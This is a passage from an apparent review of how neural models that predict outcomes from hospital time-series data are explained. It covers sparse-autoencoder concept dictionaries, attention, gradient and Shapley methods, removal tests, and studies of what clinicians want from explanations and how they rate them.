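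Two results limit how far such entries can serve as explanations. Only 21% of them reappeared when Sainsbury and colleagues retrained the dictionary from different random starts. The dictionary also lost some of the information useful for predicting death. Using the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV stays, simple classifiers predicted death with an AUROC of 0.914 from the full activations, 0.864 from counts of events and 0.836 from the dictionary entries. The loss was much smaller on another intensive-care dataset, where the AUROC was 0.880 from the full activations and 0.871 from the dictionary entries.

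### Entries with time windows and a few variables

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues structure the dictionary to suit hospital records, with each of its 1,280 entries covering a few measurements during limited periods, which they call islands. The frozen networks predict death, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than seven days from the first 48 hours in intensive care.

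The method first arranges the network's activations in a grid with 48 hours and, for MIMIC-III, 135 variables. Each cell with a measurement holds a list of activations, $h_{t,v}$, from which the method subtracts the variable's average. Every entry *k* has a direction $d_k$, a constant $b_k$, and positive weights $w_{k,v}$ on at most five variables. Its activity at hour *t* is

$$A_k(t) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{v \text{ measured at } t} w_{k,v}\, h_{t,v}^\top d_k + b_k\Big)$$

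Suppose an entry has weights of 0.5 for white cells, 0.3 for temperature and 0.2 for heart rate, with a constant of −0.1. At hour 25 the surgical patient has only a new heart rate. If the heart rate's activations match the direction with a value of 1, the activity is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. At hour 26 the white cell count arrives and matches with a value of 2, so the activity is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The activity rose because a laboratory result came in, although her infection hardly changed in that hour. An entry can therefore partly reflect how often staff took measurements.

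Next, the method finds four windows for each entry. Each window is a bell curve over time, with a centre and a width that depend on the patient's activity in that entry. A window centred on hour 26 with a width of three hours would give hour 29 a weight of 0.61 and hour 12 a weight of almost 0. The method scores each of the 5,120 possible windows by its activity relative to its length, adjusted by a learned gate, and keeps the 128 with the highest scores.

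It then tries to rebuild the whole grid from the activity inside these windows, and each entry can contribute to at most three variables. Training mainly rewards accurate rebuilding, with smaller terms that revive unused entries, keep an entry's windows apart, and favour variables from the same organ system. This stage does not use the patients' outcomes.

A separate network, the selector, then tries to find the windows behind each prediction, choosing 64 per patient. It is rewarded during training when the prediction from these windows alone matches the frozen network's prediction, and when the prediction without them is less confident.

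Finally, a language model names each entry from its three main variables, its association with death, and up to 20 example episodes. One entry, labelled "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output), combines rising creatinine and urea nitrogen with falling urine output. Patients in whom it was active had about five times the odds of dying. Other entries are less coherent. For example, the one for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, and Yeo and colleagues do not know whether this reflects diabetic patients or an accident of the data.

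None of the five networks they tested was a plain RNN. An ordinary LSTM has one list of activations per hour instead of one per cell, so the method would need changes before it could explain Mincu and colleagues' kidney model.

### Removal tests of the dictionary

To compare the dictionary with attention and gradients, Yeo and colleagues convert the selected windows into a score for each event. They run the same removal test as for the CAV clusters, replacing the highest-scoring events with the patient's nearest other reading. Higher scores in the table are better. TSR, which rescales its scores in two steps, was the strongest gradient method on all five models.

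| Model | Dictionary | Attention | TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| BAT | 0.043 | – | 0.037 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.071 |

The dictionary performed best on four models. On STraTS it matched attention, and gradient methods did far better than both. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the way STraTS averages each layer's output with its input, which makes the activations of different cells increasingly similar. When they replaced the averaging with the usual addition and normalisation, the dictionary's score for predicting death on MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to attention (0.046) and TSR (0.050). This supports their diagnosis, but changing the network does not help anyone who needs to explain the original one.

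The lead on the other models depends on how the test removes events. When Yeo and colleagues replaced each event with the variable's median, integrated gradients beat the dictionary on four of the five models, including the plain transformer (0.100 against 0.092). When they deleted events, attention was clearly ahead on HyMaTE (0.143 against 0.118) and almost level on the two transformers. The nearest reading may be the most realistic replacement, but a clearly more faithful method should also lead when events are removed in other ways.

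The selector has another advantage because, unlike attention and gradients, it is trained to optimize almost exactly what a removal test measures. Without the selector, choosing windows by activity alone gave the transformer a score of 0.037, which is below attention and less than half the 0.086 it scored with the selector. The selector also depends on the dictionary. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, it scored 0.038 when trained directly on the raw activations, compared with 0.149 when it used the dictionary.

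The time windows contribute almost nothing to faithfulness, since the score on the same task was 0.145 without them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with a modified selector reached 0.155, although its entries were so vague that the language model gave the same patient contradictory labels. Restricting each entry to a few variables mattered much more. When Yeo and colleagues lifted this restriction, the score fell to 0.061. They conclude that the windows mainly make the entries easier to read. Without the windows, the entries are active almost evenly across the 48 hours, so a reader cannot tell from them, for example, that a patient's kidneys failed before she lost consciousness.

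These tests remove events from the record, so they do not test the concepts directly. Yeo and colleagues also switched off entries inside the transformer's rebuilt activations. Switching off the 26 entries that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted risk of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 selected entries taken in random order. This is better evidence that the entries matter to the prediction than Mincu and colleagues could offer for infection on MIMIC-III. However, the rebuilt activations resemble the originals closely but not perfectly (cosine similarity 0.91).

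The choice of layer also matters. For the pretrained transformer, the score on the MIMIC-III mortality task ranged from 0.029 to 0.216 across four layers. Yeo and colleagues did not use the layer with the highest score, because on several tasks its explanations agreed with SOFA barely better than chance. The most faithful and most plausible explanations came from different layers, so they gave up some faithfulness for plausibility and used the layer with the next highest score, 0.091.

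### Retraining the dictionary

Yeo and colleagues trained the dictionary and selector three times for the same frozen transformer. They matched each entry with its closest counterpart in another run, and 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This is more encouraging than the 21% that Sainsbury and colleagues found, although the two studies measured similarity differently.

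The matched entries were not always active in the same patients. Their activity across patients had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for random pairs. Two runs might both produce an entry for creatinine and urea nitrogen, but the entries could be most active in considerably different groups of patients. If both were named "acute kidney injury", a doctor would not see that difference from the name.

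The selector was more consistent between runs when the dictionary stayed fixed. Two runs shared about 53 of their top 64 concepts for a patient, an overlap of 0.708 (shared concepts divided by all concepts in either list). When both the dictionary and the selector changed, agreement on a different ranking measure was 0.40, well above chance (0.07) but far from 1.

All these runs used one frozen network, so they do not answer the question that Yadav and Subbian raised by training 1,000 networks. The closest evidence comes from comparing dictionaries for different types of network on the same task. Between 78% and 88% of matched entries still shared two of their three variables, but the correlation of their activity fell to between 0.11 and 0.25, and the entries selected as important were largely different. The groupings of variables seem to come mostly from the data, while their importance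 depends on the network. Finding the same concept in several models is therefore weak evidence that the models use it in the same way.

The dictionary also kept most of its removal score on later patients from the same hospital. Yeo and colleagues applied the MIMIC-III version, without retraining, to MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards. The score fell from 0.149 to 0.130, compared with 0.097 for attention on the same patients.

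### Clinicians' ratings of the labels

Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 labels from the transformer's dictionary for predicting death. They saw the same kind of information as the language model that had written the labels. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful), their average ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40, and none of them gave a 1.

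Agreement between the clinicians was only fair. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 across pairs of clinicians. Six labels got a 2 from at least one clinician. Clinicians often complained that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock from heart failure), when the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. This error matters because different kinds of shock need different treatment.

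The ratings show that the labels usually fit the measurements and example patients behind them, which is evidence of their plausibility. But thirty labels are a small sample of the 479 entries that were active in more than 1% of patients.

### Written explanations with and without the labels

Yeo and colleagues also compared plain-English explanations. For 50 patients, half of them at high risk, a language model wrote one explanation of up to 150 words from the five highest-ranked concepts and their labels, and another from the 75 highest-ranked single measurements. In both cases, its input also included the predicted risk and the full table of the patient's values.

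For a patient with a 64.6% risk of death, the attention-based explanation started with a low temperature at hour 47 and then listed separate findings. The concept-based explanation described five problems: low body temperature, failing kidneys with acidic blood, respiratory failure, coma and a heart-rhythm disorder. The attention-based explanation also described a high neutrophil count as a "severe stress or septic response", which cannot be traced to the attention weights. The language model fills gaps in both explanations with its own medical knowledge, so a fluent text may not reflect the network's calculation.

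The same four clinicians compared the concept version with one based on integrated gradients, but did not judge the attention version. The table shows their majority verdicts and the verdicts of a different language model acting as judge.

| Question | Clinicians: concepts / gradients / tie | Language model: concepts / gradients / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Better at identifying clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
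| More useful for deciding what to do next | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Truer to its source analysis | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The method's largest win is on a question that favours it, because the question rewards groups of related findings over lists of single abnormalities. Usefulness matters more to a doctor, and on that question a majority of the clinicians preferred the concepts in 23 cases, but there was no majority in 18. One of the four clinicians split evenly, 22 to 22. The last question was whether the text matched the list of concepts or measurements behind it, not whether that list was faithful to the network, so the 42 ties are weak evidence about faithfulness in the usual sense.

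The four clinicians rarely agreed on individual patients. Kappa across the group was 0.04 on the concept question, 0.18 on usefulness and −0.06 on the match with the source. Yeo and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in how readily the clinicians called ties, since one called 45 ties out of 50 on the last question and another called none.

For attention, the only judgments come from the language model. It chose the concepts by 30 to 17 on the first question and by 28 to 22 on usefulness. If the two versions were equally useful, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 22 would occur by chance almost half the time.

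Yeo and colleagues then removed the concepts' labels and descriptions, leaving only the variables, time windows and values. On the first question, the language model chose the concepts over integrated gradients by only 24 to 23, and it rated them less useful than single measurements. Most of the advantage had come from the labels. Yeo and colleagues argue that the labels are a product of the dictionary, since an entry has to recur across patients before anyone can name it.

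Another control weakens that defence. When a language model first grouped each patient's highest-ranked measurements into concepts, without a dictionary, the judge preferred the resulting explanations to the dictionary's by 39 to 11 for integrated gradients and 37 to 11 for attention. Yeo and colleagues reply that such a summary can use any wording that suits the patient. When they grouped the measurements by organ without any labels, the judge preferred the dictionary's explanations by 27 to 21 for integrated gradients and 29 to 20 for attention. A hospital that only wanted readable text could get it from single-feature scores and a language model. The dictionary has the advantage of using the same concepts for every patient, so researchers can switch one off and measure what happens to the prediction.

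## What clinicians say they need from an explanation

The clinicians who rated Yeo and colleagues' labels were judging explanations that researchers had already designed. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians, before any model was installed, what they would want from an explanation. They interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Half were senior and half were still in training.

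The interviews centred on an imagined alert. The intensive-care clinicians pictured a model warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians pictured a triage model giving a high-risk rating to a patient who seemed well.

The clinicians mainly saw an explanation as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Four of the ten asked for the variables behind the model's decision. A junior intensive-care clinician said that a number alone would influence a decision less than one whose meaning was clear. The clinicians did not expect a perfect model, and would accept a weak one if they knew why it was weak, for instance because it had no access to part of the patient's history. Whether they kept using it would depend on how often it was right about their own patients.

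Tonekaboni and colleagues sorted the answers into five classes of explanation. The examples in the table are for the invented surgical patient.

| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Her white cell count and ketorolac dose raised the risk most | Requested repeatedly, for single patients and for whole populations |
| Similar patients | Earlier patients with a similar course, and what happened to them | Useful for finding a diagnosis, unappealing under time pressure |
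| Uncertainty | The model is only moderately sure of the 34% | Wanted, partly so that doubtful alerts could be held back |
| Change over time | Her risk rose as her temperature went from 37.0 to 38.4 °C | Important, especially in intensive care |
| Transparent design | A short decision tree | Welcome if it resembled their own reasoning and was not too detailed |

Feature rankings suit clinicians who want to know which variables are behind a prediction. The explanations Mincu and colleagues offer come closer to meeting the need to see change over time, because the intensive-care clinicians wanted to know which change in the patient's state had led to the prediction.

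Concept explanations are not among the five classes, but this doesn't show that clinicians would reject them. Of the seven additional questions in the interview guide, two were about the measurements that influenced the model most, one was about the model's confidence and one was about similar patients. None was about a condition such as infection or dehydration. The guide probably also made feature importance look more popular than it would have been in an open conversation.

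The sample limits the results too. All ten clinicians worked at one children's hospital, and most knew about machine learning in medicine or took part in research on it. They were also predicting how they would react to a hypothetical alert.

### Three criteria for a useful explanation

Tonekaboni and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging explanations: domain-appropriate representation, actionability and consistency. They did not apply these criteria to concept-level explanations, but the criteria suit those as well as feature rankings.

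*Domain-appropriate representation* means that an explanation makes sense for the task and leaves out what the clinician already knows. Highlighting a patient's age is useless if doctors would do the same at any age. Feature rankings often don't meet this requirement. In the kidney model of Mincu and colleagues, the type of admission record ranked third by gradients, which would not help a doctor at the bedside. A concept such as infection is a term doctors use, but it can also come too late. By hour 26 the surgical patient's doctor already suspects an infection. A concept score that rose at hour 20, with her fever, would be more useful.

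*Actionability* means the explanation helps the clinician decide what to do next, such as examining the patient, ordering a test or starting a treatment. A ranking can do this if it happens to include something the clinician can change, such as ketorolac. A concept such as dehydration suggests giving fluids, but that treatment will be wrong if the concept does not match its label.

The last criterion, *consistency*, means that an explanation should change noticeably when the prediction changes and should not vary with design choices that have no clinical meaning.

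Attention weights are not well suited to explaining changes in risk or giving consistent explanations. Because they always add up to 1, a network could give hour 26 a weight of 0.6 in a patient with a 10% risk and in another with a 60% risk. They also differ between retrained networks. In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues listed RETAIN as a way to explain change over time but warned that attention might be inconsistent. Concept scores are not clearly better, since the presence score can stay the same while the risk changes, and some concepts reversed direction after retraining in the study by Jennah and colleagues.

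The second part of the criterion can conflict with faithfulness, because retrained networks may actually rely on different inputs. Clinicians who ask for stable reasons are therefore partly asking for more stable networks.

### Features, groups or conditions

Later studies asked other clinicians similar questions, often while showing them a prototype. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, held three focus groups with 21 nurses and doctors who treat critically ill children, and showed them SHAP explanations of a model that predicted death in hospital from 146 features. All participants preferred displays that grouped the features of one measurement, such as blood pressure, over displays that listed each feature separately. Many also wanted the option to open a group and see the details.

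These groups are narrower than clinical concepts. For the surgical patient, they would combine her latest heart rate, highest heart rate and heart rate trend into one entry. Temperature and white cells would still be separate entries, and the word "infection" would not appear. The preference supports shorter lists, but gives little evidence about whether clinicians want the model's reasoning translated into conditions.

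The participants in this study also wanted clinical context. A low score on a coma scale is alarming in most patients but expected in one who is sedated, and the model did not account for sedation. Some said a 40% risk would worry them more if they knew the usual risk was 2%. Others cared more about a recent rise in risk than about a risk that had been high for days.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) gives a more direct reason to look beyond single features. Clinicians in its workshops found that visual explanations could be confusing and slow to read, especially when they had to work out how a combination of features led to a diagnosis. Mincu and colleagues raised the same difficulty, but the clinicians did not ask for concept scores as the solution.

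In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The table shows how many of the 14 made each request.

| Request | Participants |
|---|---|
| Actionable data, such as trends in vital signs | 10 |
| Patient history and other illnesses | 9 |
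| Short, simple and optional explanations | 7 |
| Certainty of the prediction and possible bias | 6 |
| Likely reasons for the deterioration | 3 |

One of the three clinicians who wanted likely reasons was a children's nurse, who would rather see a sepsis warning than an alert about temperature or heart rate, which is close to asking for concepts. The figures count only those who raised a topic themselves in an open interview, so the other 11 might also have liked to see likely reasons if someone had suggested it.

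Clinicians ask for trends in almost every study. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that already used automatic deterioration alerts. The participants said that an abnormal value may be normal for a particular patient, so the change matters more than the value. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a heart-failure study by Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), 12 of 15 professionals ranked SHAP first among three kinds of explanation, but some still asked for trajectories.

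A hospital can meet much of this demand by plotting the patient's measurements next to the prediction, without explaining the network. A feature ranking could be used to select which measurements to plot. This would be a more modest use than explaining the prediction, and doctors would notice a poor selection more easily.

Doctors in Brisbane also wanted to see the size and direction of each variable's effect. RETAIN's contributions, SHAP values and concept sensitivity can show direction, but raw attention weights can't.

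### The risk of naming a condition

The Brisbane interviews also contain an argument against concept explanations. Some participants worried that a suggested diagnosis would give clinicians tunnel vision before they had examined the patient. A nurse educator had seen colleagues become convinced that a patient had sepsis when the cause was unrelated. Blythe and colleagues recommend that models not suggest diagnoses until a clinician has assessed the patient in detail.

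Suppose an alert for the surgical patient names infection at hour 26. Her doctor might order cultures and stop looking, although bleeding after the operation could also explain her fast heart rate. An alert that listed heart rate, temperature and white cell count instead would leave more room for other causes. The doctor may still conclude that she has an infection, since all three are familiar signs of it, but would have to make that inference and could notice what doesn't fit.

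Others saw a benefit in the same kind of warning. A junior doctor in Brisbane said that a tool showing a reasonable chance of sepsis would help justify blood cultures for a patient with a slight fever and a fast heart rate. A hospital could accommodate both views by showing the concept only after the first examination, but it would lose some of the speed that makes an early alert valuable.

### Plausible reasons and treatment effects

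Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, spent about a year following the design of a tool for a neurological intensive-care unit in Zurich. The tool predicted whether patients with one type of brain haemorrhage would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. The study involved 112 people, almost all of them clinicians, and included a survey, a focus group and 11 interviews.

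The developers displayed Shapley values for laboratory results over time, but clinicians did not find them helpful. One senior doctor said "I am not a mathematician" and wanted to know what staff had done on the day the risk rose, and whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull.

Clinicians can't answer the question about mannitol from a ranking or a concept score, because both describe a model trained on associations. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that entering a lower creatinine value might reduce the predicted risk without reducing the patient's actual risk. The same applies to moving the activations away from a "dehydration" direction. Researchers need a causal model or a trial to estimate a treatment's effect.

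The clinicians trusted explanations that matched what they already knew. Established severity grades at the top of the list made sense to them, but a high white cell count did not, and one doctor suspected a random correlation. But another thought a measurement that kept appearing might be a new warning sign. In the Australian interviews, 12 of the 14 participants said that agreement with their own thinking increased their trust.

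These clinicians were asking for plausible explanations, but a plausible explanation can be unfaithful to the model. Developers who ask clinicians which explanation they prefer could therefore choose the less faithful method.

In the case study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers first gave clinicians an infant-assessment tool that offered no explanations, to see which questions they would ask. The developers had expected requests for technical accounts of the model, but the clinicians wanted explanations that they could compare with their own judgement. One clinician stressed that she would be accountable for the final decision. Such a comparison can reveal a mistake only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model did.

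To test how much conflicting explanations matter, Rahman and colleagues showed participants cases in which the model had correctly predicted a patient's deterioration, but two explanation methods named different factors or ranked them differently. Most participants were not troubled by the disagreement, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Some noted that different evidence can lead to the same decision in medicine.

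The instability of attention rankings still matters. Every alert in the exercise was correct, but a doctor on a ward does not know in advance which alerts are correct. When an alert is wrong, two conflicting explanations could lead to two different unnecessary treatments. Rahman and colleagues say future research should examine plausible predictions that conflict with clinicians' reasoning.

### Whether clinicians need explanations at all

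In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study on electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as it was highly accurate. One said they would prefer to know less because they were already overwhelmed with information.

The condition is hard to meet, since no hospital can guarantee a model's accuracy on its own patients. The review *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians consider explanations crucial when the AI disagrees with them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen it work.

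Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. They said that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but that users often can't tell whether an explanation for a single patient is sensible, so they rely on intuition. They urge thorough validation of the model instead.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports research by Ghassemi suggesting that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an argument by Babic and colleagues that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", because the black box still makes the decision and users only believe they understand it better.

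Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing, and when a method highlights an area that looks like a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the network recognised a kidney there. In a health record, glucose and body mass index have clear meanings, and seeing one of them highlighted may be enough for a doctor to judge whether the prediction is sensible.

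This is a good defence of rankings when one value is enough, but it is weaker for patterns in a recurrent network. If SHAP gives credit to the surgical patient's temperature, heart rate and white cells, her doctor will see an infection. But the network might be responding to each value separately, or to the fact that staff had ordered a blood test. The ranking doesn't show which, so the doctor is in the same position as the one who sees a kidney in the highlighted pixels.

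A concept activation vector tests for the combined pattern directly, but the doctor can't check at the bedside whether the vector represents infection or only antibiotic orders. With a feature ranking, the doctor can at least look up a listed glucose value in the chart.

Another objection is that clinical trials should settle whether a tool helps, even if no one can explain it. Cinà and colleagues attribute this view to McCoy and colleagues, who note that medicine already uses treatments that work for unknown reasons. Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can demand both a thorough evaluation and an explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial starts. Cinà and colleagues also recommend using a simple, transparent model wherever possible.

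*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital that relied heavily on whether a priest had visited the patient. Testing on other patients from the same hospital would probably not reveal the problem, since priests there visit the dying in the same way, but the model could fail in a hospital with different customs. A faithful feature ranking would reveal the priest's visit if it is an input, but a concept test would probably miss it.

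The same article cites the Hypotension Prediction Index as an example in favour of unexplained models. This commercial tool predicts low blood pressure during surgery from features of the arterial pressure wave, which its developers selected from millions of candidates. Abgrall and colleagues say that its output has no straightforward physiological explanation. A ranking of such features would mean little to a doctor, and a concept such as blood loss might mean more, but only if the network encoded it.

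If Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam are right, hospitals should not show doctors either type of explanation for a single patient. Developers could still examine a model by looking for suspicious features in a ranking averaged over many patients, or by testing whether a concept affects a whole class of predictions, which is how Kim and colleagues originally used concept activation vectors.

If Cinà and colleagues are right, feature rankings and concept-level explanations are both appropriate for bedside use, with different safeguards. A ranking would need removal tests to show that the network used the listed values. A concept would also need evidence that its label fits, such as the review of patient records that Mincu and colleagues proposed. The dispute depends partly on whether doctors who see an explanation are better at catching a wrong prediction. Abgrall and colleagues cite evidence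 that they may be worse at it.

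## How clinicians rate and use explanations they are shown

Some studies ask clinicians to rate how sensible or useful an explanation seems. These ratings can't show whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction, since a doctor may like an explanation and still make the same decision, or a worse one. Other studies therefore compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation.

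### Explaining a rise in risk

A doctor who answers an alert wants to know what has changed since the last visit. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) designed explanations to answer that question. They trained an LSTM on more than 50,000 MIMIC-III stays of over 24 hours to predict death in hospital. The network read one laboratory result or vital sign per step. They excluded drugs from the explanations because a drug can accompany a high risk without causing it. Doctors give norepinephrine, for example, to patients in shock, and it lowers their risk of dying.

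The simplest adaptation, time restriction, keeps an existing method's scores for inputs between the doctor's last visit ($t_0$) and the alert ($t_1$) and sets all others to zero. Hardt and colleagues applied it to gradients and attention weights. The scores still describe the risk at $t_1$ rather than its rise since $t_0$, so a heart rate that has been high for days can rank first.

The time-derivative method assigns each new result the change in predicted risk at the step when it arrived, $p_t - p_{t-1}$, and these changes add up exactly to the rise in risk. Because the predicted risk jumps around from one result to the next, Hardt and colleagues trained a version of the network with a penalty on these jumps, $\eta \sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2$.

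Their most elaborate method, temporal integrated gradients, compares the real record $x$ with a baseline record $b$ in which nothing has changed since $t_0$:

$$S = (x - b) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x}\bigg|_{b + \alpha (x - b)} d\alpha$$

The baseline keeps the same measurements at the same times, but replaces every value after $t_0$ with that feature's last value before $t_0$. Suppose the surgical patient's doctor last saw her at hour 12 and the alert comes at hour 26.

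| Measurement | Baseline value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, hour 20 (°C) | 37.0 | 38.4 |
| Heart rate, hour 26 (per minute) | 88 | 110 |
| White cells, hour 26 (thousand/µL) | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| Creatinine, hour 26 (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The scores are calculated from these differences as in ordinary integrated gradients, so anything up to hour 12, which is the same in both records, scores zero. Because the measurement times are also the same, the score for a new white cell count reflects only its value, not the fact that it was measured.

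For comparison, Hardt and colleagues included two statistics that don't use a neural network. The odds ratio compares the odds of death when a value falls in a certain range with the odds when it falls outside. The Rothman index divides the risk for that range by the risk for an average value. They used the odds ratio with time restriction, and both statistics with time-diffing, a stricter rule that subtracts the highest score the same test had before $t_0$, so a steadily high heart rate scores about zero.

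### What the raters thought of the results

One intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated 40 alerts. Each alert came between 12 and 24 hours after admission, when the predicted risk had risen by at least half since hour 12 and had reached at least 20%. Each patient also had to have at least 40 new events, because a doctor could simply read a shorter list.

The raters could see the chart up to hour 12. They then received the three new results that each method had picked, in random order. They scored each result from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to mean the patient had got worse, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. They scored more than 800 results.

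Hardt and colleagues also ran a check without raters. They trained a network to detect kidney injury, defined by creatinine and urine output, and tested the explanations on 100 patients with the injury. They counted an explanation as correct if its top result was a recent value of either measure.

| Method | Share of top three that raters accepted (95% interval) | Top result correct for kidney injury |
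|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |
| Gradients, time-restricted | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention, time-restricted | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Smoothed time derivatives | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio, time-diffed | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index, time-diffed | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
| Odds ratio, time-restricted | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |

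Attention did badly in both evaluations. The raters accepted about a third of its choices, and the interval for that rate overlaps the interval for random choice. In the kidney check, it was the weakest method apart from random choice. Temporal integrated gradients ranked first in both, but its lead over the odds ratio is well within the margin of error.

The odds ratio's good score also shows that the ratings are a poor measure of faithfulness. The odds ratio is calculated from outcome counts in past patients and uses nothing from the network, yet raters accepted the results it selected far more often than those selected by the network's own attention weights. The raters judged whether a result signalled deterioration in the patient, not whether the network had used it. Hardt and colleagues also generated the alerts with a separate model, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not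 be faithful to the alerts. The kidney check is closer to a test of faithfulness, because a network that detects the injury well has probably learned to use the measurements that define it.

The better methods picked partly different features for a patient with presumed sepsis whose predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The time-diffed odds ratio picked a temperature of 102.8 °F (39.3 °C), low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The raters accepted the first two but not the oxygen level, which probably counted as dangerous because patients on ventilators often have it. Temporal integrated gradients picked low urine output and two blood-pressure readings, 55 and 74 mmHg, which were not alarming in themselves but hours earlier had been 72 and 95 mmHg. The raters accepted all three. An attending physician concluded that this method was better at spotting changes from a patient's own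 baseline, which clinicians have also asked for in interviews.

Hardt and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help doctors make decisions or recognise false alerts, and say that both need further study.

### From one hour to the next

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains only how the latest set of measurements changes the prediction. It runs the network once with the new values and once with the previous values carried forward, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two predictions among the new measurements.

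Suppose that at hour 26 the surgical patient's risk would be 22% without the new entries and is 34% with them, and that only the white cell count and the antibiotic order matter. The white cell count alone raises the risk by 7 points, the antibiotic alone by 3, and both together by 12. The white cell count adds 7 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 8. The antibiotic adds 3 or 5, so its score is 4. The scores sum to the 12-point increase. A value that lowered the risk would have a negative score. With many new values, the method samples 25 random orderings instead of trying them all.

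The method is fast because it uses only the newest values, but its explanation at hour 26 cannot include the patient's fever at hour 20, even if the fever makes the white cell count matter more. A doctor returning after 14 hours would need the longer window that Hardt and colleagues used.

Kim, Mun and colleagues evaluated their method with removal tests on an LSTM, which measure faithfulness rather than clinicians' opinions. One test used predictions of deterioration within 24 hours on MIMIC-III. Removing the top-ranked quarter of the newest values, one after another, changed the predictions by 22.59 on their measure, compared with 13.95 for DeepLIFT, the next best method. Measured by the fall in AUROC, their method came fourth of nine, close behind the leaders. The test may have favored their method because it replaced removed values with the previous ones, as the method does when it calculates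 its scores. The comparison did not include attention.

### Ratings of attention maps

*Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026) describes a model that sorts patients with rare diseases into risk groups during rehabilitation. The model is a graph network, not an RNN. Twelve rehabilitation specialists rated 100 randomly chosen attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave to each type of data in each week.

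| Question | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Consistent with medical knowledge | 4.01 |
| Clinically relevant | 3.82 |
| Actionable | 3.54 |
| Potentially misleading | 2.31 |

The specialists rated the maps highest for agreement with what they already knew and lower for whether they could act on them. Some maps highlighted unexpected features with no clear medical reason. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the maps with another type of explanation or with random maps, so it is hard to say how good a rating of 3.82 is. They warn that attention maps are not definitive explanations, but still write in their discussion that the weights provide a "transparent rationale" for the predictions. The ratings don't support that claim because they measure only plausibility.

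Ratings of feature scores have similar limits. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) examined whether 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians understood the SHAP values for a sepsis test and found them useful. Both are necessary for a good decision but don't guarantee one.

### Why more trust can mean less accuracy

An explanation that persuades doctors to follow a model more often will improve their decisions if the model is usually right and worsen them if it is usually wrong. For example, doctors might follow 60% of a model's alerts without explanations and 80% with them, regardless of whether the alerts are right. They respond well when they follow a right alert or ignore a wrong one.

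| Alerts that are right | Good responses without explanations | Good responses with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 32% |

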